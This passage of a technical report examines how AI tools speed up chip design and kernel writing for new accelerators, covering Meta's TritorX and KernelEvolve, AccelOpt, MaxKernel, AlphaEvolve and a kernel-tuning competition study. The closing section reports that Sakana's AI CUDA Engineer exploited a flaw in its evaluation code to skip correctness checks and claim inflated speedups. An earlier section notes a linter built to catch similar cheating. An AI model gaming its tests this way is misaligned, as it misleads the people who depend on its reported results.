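where *G* is the original writing time, *s* is the AI speedup, *H* is coordination and review, *V* is full verification and Λ is the share of verification that engineers have to repeat. *O* is the time spent keeping track of which results are still valid. If a quarter of the verification needs repeating and the tracking takes 4 units, the total falls to 32.5, about three times as fast as before. If the change affects the whole chip, engineers have to repeat everything and the total is 85, slightly worse than without the tracking.

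Wang invented these numbers, and real projects do many tasks in parallel. Wang also acknowledges that AI could speed up verification. But the benchmark results support the general point, because agents are already good at writing RTL and less reliable at showing that it is correct.

Wang also considers three scenarios for a whole chip project in roughly 2027 to 2031, again with assumed numbers. In the middle scenario, writing the specification and RTL becomes four times as fast and verification twice as fast. Physical design checks speed up by 25%, fabrication by 3% and testing of the finished silicon by 20%. Together, these changes cut the time to a qualified chip by 32%. The time falls by 14% in the cautious scenario and by half in the optimistic one.

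Nearly all of the saving comes before tape-out. In the middle scenario, Wang's inputs imply that the work up to tape-out shrinks from 70% of the original schedule to about 40%, even after adding time to manage the test evidence. Everything after tape-out shrinks only from 30% to 28%, or to 25% in the optimistic scenario.

### Could a chip project take six to nine months?

Some people in the industry expect much larger savings. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026) predicts that many advanced chip projects will take six to nine months, and considers it credible that timelines could shrink to a third of today's length. Chen is a senior architect at Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips.

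His main reason is that teams now often take days to fix design problems that once took weeks, or sometimes a whole quarter. He also says that the turnaround for test chips is starting to fall from months towards days, and that engineers can reproduce some faults on real hardware instead of waiting for long simulations. He expects teams to save more time as people wait, coordinate and hand over work less.

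Krishna and colleagues go further, predicting that teams with systems like theirs will take the most complex designs to tape-out in three to six months. They build such a system, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction. OpenAI claims nine months for Jalapeño, though the meaning of that figure depends on the start and end dates.

Chen's argument is plausible for the design work. Waiting for feedback takes up much of a chip project's time, and faster feedback shortens every round of corrections, which Wang's model of a single change doesn't capture. But Chen's post is short, and he gives no dates or figures for any particular project. He also doesn't say whether the six to nine months include fabrication. If they do, three or four months in the factory would leave two to six months for everything else, with little room for a respin. Chen expects manufacturing capacity to become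 a more visible constraint as design speeds up.

In the 2024 Wilson Research Group survey, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late. Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, sponsored the survey. Participants reported on their own projects, and they may disagree about what counts as success. A project can also be late because its deadline was unrealistic. Wang therefore warns against using year-to-year changes in these figures as evidence that design tools are getting better or worse. Still, the figures suggest that most projects go back to the factory at least once.

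### What faster design does to the time after delivery

If a team finishes a chip design three months sooner, the first samples can arrive three months sooner. But a faster design doesn't by itself speed up the bring-up, qualification and software work after the samples arrive. AI in design can shorten this later period in two ways.

Better verification can prevent respins. If a respin adds five months, reducing the chance of needing one from 60% to 40% saves an average of one month between the first samples and production. But if a team uses AI to tape out one month earlier and this raises the chance of a respin by more than 20 percentage points, the team loses time on average. Given the failures in AIChipBench, a team might do better to spend some of the time AI saves on more verification.

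AI can also give programmers an accurate simulator or emulator earlier. An emulator needs the chip's RTL, so finishing the RTL two months sooner makes the emulator available two months sooner. But if tape-out also happens two months sooner, programmers have no extra time before the samples arrive. They gain time only if the simulator becomes available earlier relative to the samples, for example because AI writes it from the specification before the RTL is ready. The simulator also has to be correct, or programmers could build its mistakes into their kernels. The best agent in DVBench wrote an exact reference model on 67 of 95 tasks.

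Faster design can even lengthen the time from hardware delivery to production. In another hypothetical project, the architecture is fixed at month 0, the design takes 12 months, and the first samples arrive four months after tape-out. The software takes 16 months. Once both the samples and the software are ready, the team needs three more months to reach production.

| Invented case | First samples | Software ready | Production | Samples to production |
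|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | month 16 | month 16 | month 19 | 3 months |
| Design twice as fast | month 10 | month 16 | month 19 | 9 months |
| Software twice as fast | month 16 | month 8 | month 19 | 3 months |
| Both twice as fast | month 10 | month 8 | month 13 | 3 months |

Doubling the speed of design alone brings the samples forward by six months, but they then wait six months for software. Production starts on the same date as before, so the time from samples to production triples. Doubling the speed of software work alone doesn't bring production forward either, because the software has to wait for the chip. Doubling the speed of both brings production forward by six months.

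In practice, programmers would probably finish sooner if they had real chips to test on, so faster design alone might let production start a little earlier. The time from samples to production would still be much longer than before, so someone who looked only at that interval could conclude that the team had become slower.

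## Getting a model's operations to run on a new chip

A new accelerator can't run a whole model until every operator in that model has a working kernel. Engineers write most AI models in PyTorch, a software framework whose core library, ATen, contains hundreds of operators. Operator coverage is the share of these that run on a particular chip. The figure depends on how one counts operators. For instance, *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written kernels, counts the ordinary absolute-value operator and the version that overwrites its input as separate problems.

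Meta has built two AI systems that write kernels for its MTIA chips. TritorX is designed to cover as many operators as possible, which is the first priority for a new chip. KernelEvolve is also designed to make the kernels fast.

### One missing operator can hold back a whole model

A missing kernel can prevent a model from running on a chip, while a slow one wastes some of the chip's capacity. Meta's ad-ranking models use more than 200 operators just to prepare raw data for the neural network. One of these, MapId, replaces a long ID number with its position in a table of known IDs. MapId does very little arithmetic, but it relies on several smaller PyTorch operators, and five of them had no kernel on MTIA 2i. Three of those kernels were still missing on a later generation, MTIA v3.

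When an accelerator lacks a kernel for a data-preparation operation, the CPU in its server is a poor substitute. Meta says this CPU is too small for the work and already busy moving data to and from the chips, and that a larger one would cancel much of the saving from using accelerators. Meta can therefore either delay the model until someone writes the kernel or prepare the data on separate CPU servers and send it across the network.

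Meta measured how much the separate servers slowed responses for one production model on MTIA. The table gives response times in milliseconds. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish.

| Percentile | Client prepares the data and calls the chip | Separate CPU servers prepare the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 39 | 58 |
| 75th | 44 | 65 |
| 90th | 46 | 73 |
| 99th | 61 | 97 |

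Meta describes the 97 ms as a 25% degradation, but it uses the 97 ms itself as the baseline, which is unusual. At the 99th percentile, data preparation took 16 ms and the call from the CPU servers to the chip took 57 ms, so Meta expected a total of 73 ms without extra network delay. The remaining 24 ms is 25% of 97 ms but 33% of 73 ms. The 97 ms is also 59% longer than the 61 ms in the other arrangement.

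Neither arrangement ran the data preparation on the chip, and the 61 ms probably excludes the time the client spent on it. The figures therefore measure the delay added by an extra group of servers, and only indirectly the effect of a missing kernel. That delay still matters because Meta's ad system has to respond in under 100 ms.

Other chip designers face the same problem. *KernelCraft*, by Nie, Wu and colleagues, argues that writing low-level kernels by hand delays the market release of new accelerators.

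### How TritorX covers hundreds of operators

Hammond and colleagues described TritorX in December 2025. It uses language models that anyone can download, mainly Meta's Code World Model (CWM) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, without any extra training on MTIA code. The model writes the kernels, but a fixed program decides what happens next. Each operator goes through the same cycle:

1. The program gives the model PyTorch's description of the operator and three working MTIA kernels as examples. The model writes a kernel and a wrapper, which checks the inputs and launches the kernel.
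2. A linter, which checks code without running it, rejects any function that MTIA doesn't support. It also catches cheating, such as calling PyTorch's existing version of the operator or moving the data back to the CPU.
3. A compiler translates the code for the chip. If this fails, a second language model can shorten the error log before the first one sees it.
4. The chip runs the kernel on test inputs, and a CPU runs PyTorch's own version on the same inputs. The program checks that the results agree.
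5. If a test fails, the model receives both results, or a debugger's report if the chip crashed, and tries again. It can make up to 15 attempts before the program starts a new session, and it gets three sessions per operator.

Log-sigmoid, a simple mathematical function, took three attempts. The linter rejected the first version because it used a logarithm function that MTIA doesn't offer. The second failed to compile because the chip's exponential and logarithm functions don't accept 16-bit numbers. The third converted the numbers to 32 bits, did the calculation and converted the result back.

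Hammond and colleagues first tried putting MTIA's rules into the prompt. This took a lot of manual work, partly because a new accelerator's documentation tends to lag behind the rest of its software. Error messages turned out to be a better way to give the model the same information.

TritorX produced correct kernels for 481 of 568 operators, or 84.7%. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed all its operator's tests in OpInfo, PyTorch's own test suite. There were more than 20,000 tests in total. The 568 operators exclude 61 from the original list, including those that use complex numbers, which MTIA doesn't support, and those that generate random numbers, because their results are hard to compare.

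The 84.7% figure also combines many runs with different models and settings. A single standard run covered 72.0% of operators with GPT-OSS and 55.3% with CWM. On 200 MTIA chips, 95% of a run finished within two hours, and the slowest operators took another six to eight hours. Repeating a run overnight is therefore practical, and it increases total coverage because the model succeeds on different operators each time.

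### How much of a model TritorX could move

Hammond and colleagues then tested TritorX on the operators of four models: NanoGPT, a small language model; DLRM, a public recommendation model; and two of Meta's internal recommendation models. They recorded the inputs each operator received during one training step and used these inputs as tests.

| Model | All operators covered | Existing kernels that passed on the model's inputs | After TritorX revised them |
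|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | 87.2% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| DLRM | 81.4% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Meta model 1 | 79.8% | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Meta model 2 | 80.6% | 81.7% | 87.3% |

The last two columns cover only operators that have OpInfo tests. On this measure, TritorX covered 80–87% of the operators in each of the four large models, so each model would still have needed other kernels for the rest. The "80+%" in the paper's conclusion refers to this share of each model's operators, not to the share of models brought onto the chip.

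The share of operators that work on a new chip can be a poor guide to the share of models that will run on it. If a model needs 50 operators and each has an independent 84.7% chance of working, the chance that all 50 work is about one in 4,000. Even at 99% coverage, it is only 61%. Real failures are not independent, and engineers will write the most important missing kernels by hand, but the last few operators still matter far out of proportion to their number.

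In their slides for the MLSys 2026 conference, Hammond and colleagues report a better result, with generated operators working "out of the box" for four production models. The slides don't include the number of each model's operators that TritorX had written.

Performance was outside the scope of TritorX. One kernel shown in the paper, for the layer normalisation operation, reads its input one number at a time, which can give correct results but use the chip inefficiently.

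### How KernelEvolve searches for fast kernels

Meta's January 2026 paper on KernelEvolve treats kernel writing as a search. An engineer specifies an operator and a chip, and a language model writes candidate kernels. Candidates that give wrong results score zero. For the others, the score is usually PyTorch's running time divided by the candidate's, so a kernel twice as fast as PyTorch scores 2.

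KernelEvolve arranges the candidates in a tree, where each new kernel revises an earlier one. It can either revise only the best candidate so far or also try weaker ones, which may lead to better kernels. For simple operators, KernelEvolve wrote ten independent drafts and then used test results to guide 40 further steps. For a convolution on NVIDIA's H100, it took 300 steps, and the best kernel was more than three times as fast as the early drafts. The search stops when it reaches a target, runs out of budget or no longer makes progress.

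Language models are trained on plenty of public code for NVIDIA GPUs but almost none for MTIA. Without help, they write GPU-style code that fails to compile on MTIA or gives wrong answers. Meta therefore keeps a library of more than 100 documents on its different chips, including hardware manuals, coding rules and example kernels. KernelEvolve retrieves the relevant documents at each step, such as the pages on the chip's memory when a kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory. It also saves successful kernels as starting points for similar tasks.

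After each attempt, KernelEvolve compares the kernel's results with PyTorch's and uses profilers to find where the time went. On MTIA, the profilers measure how busy each processing unit is, how long it waits and how much data it moves. When a kernel crashes, the model can inspect and edit the C++ code that the compiler produced, then rerun it within seconds.

To test correctness, Meta used KernelEvolve to generate kernels for 160 ATen operators on each of three chips: NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and MTIA v3. All 480 combinations passed. This doesn't show that KernelEvolve covers operators better than TritorX, because it was tested on a much shorter list of mostly simple operations and could use stronger language models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.

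### What the 17-fold speedup covers

Meta reports speedups of up to 17 times over PyTorch. The largest is for one kernel on MTIA that calculates gradients for a normalisation step during training. Speedups in the paper's other production examples range from 1.25 to 9.8 times.

Large speedups often mean that the chip's existing software was poor. KernelEvolve's convolution kernel was 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version on the H100 and 6.5 times as fast on MTIA v3. Compared with a faster PyTorch version of the same calculation, it was 1.6 times as fast on the H100 and 4.7 times as fast on MTIA v3. NVIDIA's libraries have had many years of tuning, so there was less to improve.

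The gains also depend on the size of the input. Meta optimised the convolution kernel for the sizes its models use, and on one much larger input the kernel took about twice as long as the faster of PyTorch's versions. For MapId on MTIA 2i, the generated kernel cut the running time from 8.1 ms to 2.0 ms for a batch of 50,000, but increased it from 0.40 ms to 0.51 ms for a batch of 2,000. Meta switches back to PyTorch's version whenever that is faster.

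Whole models speed up less than their most improved kernels, because each kernel takes up only part of the running time. In its April 2026 post, Meta reports that KernelEvolve raised throughput on systems already in use, by more than 25% for training an ads model on MTIA and by more than 60% for inference with another on NVIDIA GPUs.

Meta also claims that KernelEvolve cuts development from weeks to hours. The "weeks" are Meta's estimate that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one chip. The paper includes no timed trial comparing experts with KernelEvolve on the same kernels. Still, the search itself could plausibly take hours, because its tests are automated and it has a large pool of chips. The claim doesn't cover the time people spend preparing documentation for a new chip, reviewing kernels or testing whole models.

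### Writing operators before the chip arrives

Kernel work finished before the first samples arrive doesn't add to the time between delivery and production. Hammond and colleagues tested whether TritorX could do kernel work this early by running it on a simulator of a future MTIA chip. A single run with GPT-OSS covered 73.1% of operators, almost the same as the 72.0% on existing silicon. They also gave the compiler and chip engineers a record of the failures and missing features the run exposed.

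A hypothetical chip needs 100 kernels, and each takes one engineer four weeks to write, so a team of ten needs 40 weeks. An accurate simulator is ready at tape-out, and the samples arrive 16 weeks later.

| Invented case | Kernel work left when samples arrive |
|---|---|
| Engineers wait for the samples | 40 weeks |
| Engineers start on the simulator at tape-out | 24 weeks |
| AI writes 85 kernels on the simulator, engineers write 15 | about 2 weeks |

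In the last case, the team needs six weeks to write the 15 difficult kernels and three and a half weeks to review the other 85, at two days each. It finishes well before the samples arrive. The remaining two weeks are for repairs, assuming that a fifth of the AI-written kernels fail on the real chip and that each takes an engineer a week to fix.

Starting early saves 16 weeks even without AI, so an evaluation should credit AI only with the further 22 weeks. The launch date may also move by less than either figure, because qualification or installation can end up taking longest. This example covers only the work of making kernels correct, not making them fast.

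The two systems therefore suit different stages. TritorX can write correct kernels on a simulator while the factory makes the chip. KernelEvolve's search depends on measured running times, so most of its tuning has to wait for sample chips. It also needs enough of them to test many candidate kernels, while hardware engineers want the same chips for bring-up.

AI also makes the work easier to repeat. Meta says it can ship a new MTIA chip about every six months. If an expert needs up to eight weeks to tune one kernel, a new chip may replace the old one soon after the kernel is ready. An automated system can rewrite all the kernels whenever the chip, compiler or model changes.

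Meta argues that engineers will spend their time on a new chip curating hardware documents for KernelEvolve instead of writing thousands of kernels. This should be much less work, but it could cause new delays because the documentation is often late, as Hammond and colleagues found. TritorX relies on error messages, so it may be the safer way to get the first correct kernels.

### Where kernels written early can fail

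A simulator imitates a chip as its designers intended it. If the silicon has a fault, or the simulator's developers misunderstood how the chip handles memory, a kernel can pass every simulated test and fail on the first sample. Some faults depend on timing or heavy load, like the deadlock Meta found in MTIA 2i during a stress test. Hammond and colleagues don't report how many of the kernels that passed on the simulator later worked on the finished chip. That figure would be the best evidence of how much bring-up work TritorX removes.

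Tests can also miss the inputs that real models use. In the four-model experiment, 16–20% of the kernels that had passed all their OpInfo tests failed on the models' own inputs. *Kernel Forge* (2026) describes the same weakness in benchmarks that use random data or a few fixed sizes, because a real model may call an operator with different sizes, memory layouts and settings. Engineers can reduce this problem by recording a model's inputs while it runs on existing hardware, but they can't do this for a model that nobody has built yet.

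Numerical errors are harder to find because the program keeps running. The layer normalisation kernel in the TritorX paper calculates the variance of a set of numbers as the average of their squares minus the square of their average. This is correct in exact arithmetic. But if the numbers are close to 10,000 and differ by about 1, their squares are close to 100 million, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values are 8 apart. The rounding error can then be larger than the variance. A test that uses only small numbers wouldn't reveal the problem.

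Faster methods can add further errors. MTIA can look up some functions in a table instead of calculating them, which saves time but may reduce accuracy. Meta's post says KernelEvolve checks for "bitwise accuracy", meaning identical results, but the paper describes a comparison that allows small differences. Some tolerance is reasonable because correct kernels can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. However, small errors could build up over a long training run, and the TritorX experiment recorded only one training step per model.

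The uncovered operators may also be the ones that models need most. TritorX covered 96% of the operators that rearrange data, but only 64–71% of those in its deep-learning category, depending on the language model it used. OpInfo doesn't test the special operators that Meta writes for its own models, and each new type of model can add more. Hammond and colleagues warn in their slides that generated kernels are "only as good as their tests". They expect AI to produce more kernels than people can review, and think that fully automatic checks will be essential.

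### Neither paper measures a platform's time to production

Both papers make claims about the whole schedule. Hammond and colleagues write of bringing complete sets of operators online in "hours rather than months". Meta makes the broader claim that KernelEvolve cuts the time from hardware deployment to production readiness "from months to hours". Neither paper gives dates for a platform's arrival and entry into production, with or without the AI system. They measure how many kernels passed, how fast the kernels ran and how long a TritorX run took.

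A new platform can't go from delivery to production in hours, because the hardware still has to pass qualification and the complete models still need testing. An estimate of hours may be right when the servers already work and a model lacks only a few kernels. Writing those kernels in a day could bring the model's launch forward by weeks.

Meta's Artemis chip took one month to reach production, but that was before the TritorX and KernelEvolve papers, so it doesn't show whether those tools shorten the time. When Meta described its newer MTIA chips in March 2026, it attributed the faster move from silicon to production to shared chassis, racks and networks, and mentioned TritorX and KernelEvolve only as tools for writing kernels.

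## Tuning kernels and judging a reported speedup

A kernel can give correct results and still be too slow for production. According to *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), after NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, attention kernels took about a year to reach roughly 37% of the chip's theoretical peak speed and another year to approach 85%. Companies used H100s during those two years, but they got less work out of each one than they could later. On a less familiar chip, slow kernels can delay the launch itself, because an operator has little reason to move a model to a chip that runs it slowly.

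AI can speed up this tuning. Published speedups for AI-tuned kernels range from about 1.1 times to more than 20,000 times, but most of them are a poor guide to how much faster a whole model will run.

### The tuning loop

Most AI systems for tuning kernels repeat six steps:

1. A language model reads the current kernel and some information about the chip, then proposes a change.
2. A compiler translates the new kernel. If this fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
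3. A test program compares the kernel's results with those of a trusted version.
4. The chip runs each correct kernel several times, and the program records how long it takes.
5. A profiler shows where the time went, such as how long the arithmetic units waited for data.
6. The model uses the profile to plan the next change, usually starting from one of the fastest kernels so far.

Meta's KernelEvolve is one such system. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many others by how they learn from failed attempts, what knowledge they store, how they use profiles and how they divide the work among agents.

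### What an agent can change

An agent sets the tile size, balancing reuse of each number against the limited fast memory on the chip. It also decides which data to keep in that memory and which to send back to HBM.

Fusion combines several operators into one kernel. Without it, each kernel writes its result to HBM and the next kernel reads it back. A fused kernel finishes all the steps while the data is still on the chip. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that looks up entries in eight tables and joins the results. It replaces nine separate operations and runs 6.9 times as fast as the best PyTorch version.

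An agent can also overlap data movement with arithmetic. Suppose a tile takes 6 microseconds to fetch and 5 to process. A kernel that alternates between the two needs 11 microseconds per tile. If it fetches the next tile while it processes the current one, it needs 6. But the chip then has to hold two tiles at once, so the agent may have to make the tiles smaller.

These choices affect one another, so reaching a good kernel can take several steps. One AccelOpt kernel multiplied matrices and then applied softmax, which turns each row of numbers into shares that add up to one. The original version kept its intermediate results for a second pass over the data, but they didn't fit on the chip and spilled into HBM. The agents first recomputed the results instead of storing them, which stopped the spilling but added a matrix multiplication. In a later round, they removed that multiplication without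 bringing back the spilling.

### Results on chips that models know little about

Language models write much worse kernels for chips for which they have seen little code. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, Chun (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2, given four attempts at each kernel, succeeded on 92% of tasks in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language, but only 14% in Ascend C, a language for Huawei's chips. Models have the same disadvantage on a new accelerator, but feedback from the tuning loop can make up for much of it.

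AccelOpt tunes kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips without expert optimisation advice. One agent reads a kernel's profile and plans a change, a second writes the code, and a third summarises what made some kernels faster than others. Each of the 16 rounds starts from six kernels. The system makes twelve plans for each kernel and tries every plan twice, which gives 144 new kernels. The six best go into the next round.

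Zhang and colleagues tested AccelOpt on 14 kernels from real models. Average speed rose from 49% to 61% of the theoretical peak on Trainium 1 and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2, a speedup of roughly a quarter to a third. The starting kernels came mostly from Amazon's compiler, so they were a reasonable baseline. Amazon had published three hand-written versions of one kernel. The best of these reached 52.7% of peak, and AccelOpt's version reached 54.6%.

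The search cost only $139 for a full set of runs on Trainium 1 with a freely downloadable model. Repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 4 for kernels, without the loop, cost $5,807 and gave slightly worse results. Storing summaries of past successes didn't improve the best kernels, but it cut the cost of reaching similar speeds by 16–17%.

MaxKernel does similar work for Google's TPUs. Wang, Cai and colleagues tested it on 50 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro (*MaxKernel*, 2026). The average in the last column counts any kernel slower than the standard compiler's version as matching that version's speed.

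| Method | Correct, out of 50 | Faster than the compiler | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts per task with no feedback | 10 | 6 | 1.08 |
| One tuning loop of five rounds (median of five runs) | 48 | 22 | 1.39 |
| Best kernel from five such loops | 50 | 34 | 1.62 |

Feedback made most of the difference. Without it, even 100 attempts failed on 40 of the tasks.

On the eight tasks for which human experts had already written tuned kernels, MaxKernel's best kernels averaged 2.69 times the compiler's speed, and the experts' averaged 2.43. (The paper's introduction gives 2.32 and 2.02.) MaxKernel's lead depends on one task, where it reached 6.74 and the expert 2.41. Without that task, the experts' average is slightly higher, at 2.43 compared with 2.36. On another task, the expert's kernel was more than three times as fast as MaxKernel's. The best approach for an operator is therefore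 to run the loop and still have an expert check the most important kernels.

### Three kernels in twelve days

Chun's study comes closest to the conditions of bring-up. In September 2026, Chun entered a competition to speed up three kernels on RNGD, an accelerator from FuriosaAI. The kernels were parts of one layer of Google's Gemma 4 12B language model. RNGD has its own programming language, which is recent and has little documentation, and entrants could use the chips only through a shared queue.

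The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, first had to learn about the chip. They summarised the language's manual and checked all 716 citations in the summary against the original. They also ran small test programs to see how the hardware behaved. In one, two halves of the chip together loaded data only 1.47 times as fast as one half alone, so some shared part limited the rate. Finally, they turned compiler errors and test results into rules about which code the chip would accept.

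Partway through, the organisers released a new version of the programming tools, so the agents had to move their kernels to it and recheck what they had learned. Of the 141 rules in the final list, 45 remained unconfirmed. Teams working on new chips can expect similar interruptions, since a new chip's software changes often.

These are the results after twelve days. The "minimum" is an estimate of the fewest clock cycles the chip would need to load the model's weights.

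| Kernel | Original cycles | Final cycles | Speedup | Original ÷ minimum | Final ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention input | 250,514 | 66,817 | 3.75 | 4.6 | 1.22 |
| Attention output | 404,633 | 36,227 | 11.17 | 14.0 | 1.25 |
| Feed-forward block | 3,703,473 | 193,246 | 19.16 | 21.3 | 1.11 |

The average speedup was 9.3-fold, and Chun's entry ranked seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard. All three final kernels are close to the estimated minimum, and the speedups differ so much mainly because some of the original kernels were much further from it than others. The 19-fold speedup therefore doesn't mean that the agents did five times better on the feed-forward block than on the attention input.

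Chun's study shows that agents can bring kernels for an unfamiliar chip near the chip's performance limit in under two weeks, with little human help. Chun didn't time human experts on the same kernels, so we can't tell from the study how many weeks the agents saved.

### When test hardware becomes the limit

Up to 36 agents worked on the three kernels at once, but Chun's account could run only two jobs on the chips at a time, each lasting at most 70 seconds. The agents could write new kernels much faster than they could test them.

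The agents first tried to save chip time by relying on the compiler's predictions. This worked for large changes but not for small ones. The compiler predicted that four versions of one kernel would be 6.7–14% faster, but on the chip they were at most 2.7% faster. After that, the agents used predictions only to discard weak candidates and measured the rest on the chip.

The measurements were unreliable too. Under the competition's first grading system, repeated runs of the same attention-output kernel typically differed by 8.5%. Most single changes that the agents tried on the feed-forward kernel gained less than 3%. With that much noise, a single run can't show whether a change that small helped.

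A later grading system reduced the noise to below 1%, but the agents still needed repeated runs. They compared each new kernel with the current best in up to 11 pairs of runs. A full comparison takes about 13 minutes at the maximum job length, plus time in the queue. Chun estimates that a change with no real benefit still passed 7–9% of the time.

Detecting small gains takes a lot of chip time. If single runs vary by 0.7%, as they did for the attention-input kernel, the average difference over 11 pairs is uncertain by about 0.3%. A real gain of 1% will nearly always pass Chun's test, but a real gain of 0.5% will pass only about half the time. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

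During bring-up, the number of chips available for measurements can matter more than the speed of writing code. Suppose a team has 20 sample chips and 50 important kernels that each need 400 hours of measurements. The measurements take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A language model that writes kernels ten times faster doesn't shorten this, while having 100 chips would cut it to about eight days.

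The shortage is worst when only a few engineering samples exist, and it should ease once whole racks arrive. A company that buys its accelerators may then be able to finish tuning quickly after delivery if it sets aside enough chips. Chun also recommends a stable test environment that other users can't disturb.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's production systems

An early example of AI tuning in production is AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It uses Gemini models to write many versions of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the 23% is an average speedup over a method designed by experts.

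Google also said, without giving exact figures, that AlphaEvolve cut the engineering time for such work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. The kernel was for a model that Google was already training, so the result doesn't measure time to production. But if the same saving holds on a new chip, it would apply to each important kernel that experts would otherwise tune by hand.

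The 2025 announcement also reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, a change Google adopted for an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in the design of new TPUs and reports that it took two days to find better rules for what a cache should keep, work that had previously taken people months. Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. One early user, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran it on the AMD GPUs of its Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory called this "an encouraging first step" and gave no speedup. None of these announcements includes the time a new TPU took to reach production.

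### From a kernel speedup to a system speedup

A 23% faster kernel cut training time by only 1% because the kernel accounts for a small part of the training. If a kernel takes a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole workload becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. The first term in the denominator is the part of the running time that doesn't change, and the second is what remains of the kernel's part. Suppose a workload takes 100 seconds and one kernel accounts for 20 of them. If the kernel becomes twice as fast, it takes 10 seconds and the whole workload takes 90. With *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 2, the formula gives the same answer, a speedup of 1.11. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the workload would be only 1.25 times faster.

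The formula also gives a kernel's share of the total time from the reported savings. A kernel that becomes 1.23 times faster saves about 19% of its own time. If this cuts Gemini's training time by 1%, the kernel must originally have taken about 5% of that time.

Engineers bringing up a new chip can use the formula to check whether kernel tuning can make a model fast enough. Suppose the model runs at half the speed the operator needs. If the kernels that could be improved take 70% of the running time, they must run 3.5 times as fast. If they take only 40%, tuning them can make the model at most 1.67 times as fast, which is less than the doubling it needs.

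The hardware separately limits the possible speedup. A workload already running at 60% of the chip's limit can speed up by at most 1/0.6, or 1.67 times, on that chip. To find the limit for a Trainium kernel, Zhang and colleagues calculated how long the chip would need to move the data, do the matrix multiplications and do the other arithmetic. These can all happen at the same time, so the longest of the three times is the shortest possible running time. Two of AccelOpt's searches stopped making progress at 82–83% of the limit, which left room for at most a further 1.2-fold speedup.

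This ceiling holds only for a given calculation. If engineers store the weights in fewer bits, the chip has less data to move and the ceiling rises. But the model may become less accurate, so the two versions don't do quite the same work.

### Why a mature chip has less to gain

Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of running time on NVIDIA's A100 that AI-written kernels could affect. They assumed that AI could not improve NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library or other highly tuned code, and added up the time spent in the remaining kernels. The last column of the table applies the formula to their figures.

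| Workload | Share open to improvement | Speedup if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 70 billion parameters, inference | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters, inference | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| DLRM recommendation model, training | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50 image model, training | 55.3% | 2.24 |
| DLRM recommendation model, inference | 58.2% | 2.39 |

The kernels that GPT-5.6 actually wrote would save far less. Agarwal and colleagues expect a gain of about 1% on large language models and 8.6% on DLRM inference. Their assumption may be too strict, since AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication kernel and Google reports a speedup of up to 32.5% for a version of FlashAttention. Even so, large language models on NVIDIA GPUs are a hard target because they spend most of their time in the code that NVIDIA and others have tuned the most.

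A new chip has no such library at first. Its matrix multiplication and attention kernels may be as poorly tuned as the rest, so nearly all of the running time is open to improvement.

In *KForge*, Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026) used Gimlet Labs' tuning system of the same name on an NVIDIA B200 to improve three kernels in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's tuned software for running language models. Tested alone, the new kernels ran at 0.99 to 1.43 times the speed of NVIDIA's, but throughput in a complete run of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model rose by only 2.12%.

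The 1.43 speedup applies to one kernel processing 128 requests at a time, while the complete run handled eight. With eight requests, the three kernels' speedups were 1.13, 1.08 and 0.99. The best of these saves 11% of a kernel's time, so the three kernels together probably took at least a fifth of the run. The result looks trustworthy because repeated runs differed by less than 0.1%. The researchers had to fix the chip's clock speed and switch off NVIDIA's automatic kernel selection to get measurements this steady.

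On Intel's Arc B580, which has few tuned kernels, KForge's kernels averaged 5.13 times the speed of the faster of two PyTorch versions across 37 tasks. Part of this speedup came from doing the matrix multiplications with 16-bit numbers. The tasks were also short tests, so the gain on a whole model could be much smaller. Sereda and colleagues still have good reason to call KForge a bring-up tool for such hardware.

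### How reported speedups mislead

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system it said could make kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Other people then tested the kernels and couldn't confirm the speedups. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025) wrote that the system "marked its own homework". The updated article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana acknowledged the problem within days.

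Later figures are much lower. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists the AI CUDA Engineer at an average speedup of 1.36 and a geometric mean of 1.21 on one level of KernelBench, a standard set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n speedups, so a few huge results distort it less than they distort the ordinary average. For speedups of 1, 1, 1 and 10, the ordinary average is 3.25 and the geometric mean is 1.78. Even the geometric mean can overstate the typical gain, since three of the four kernels in this example got no faster.

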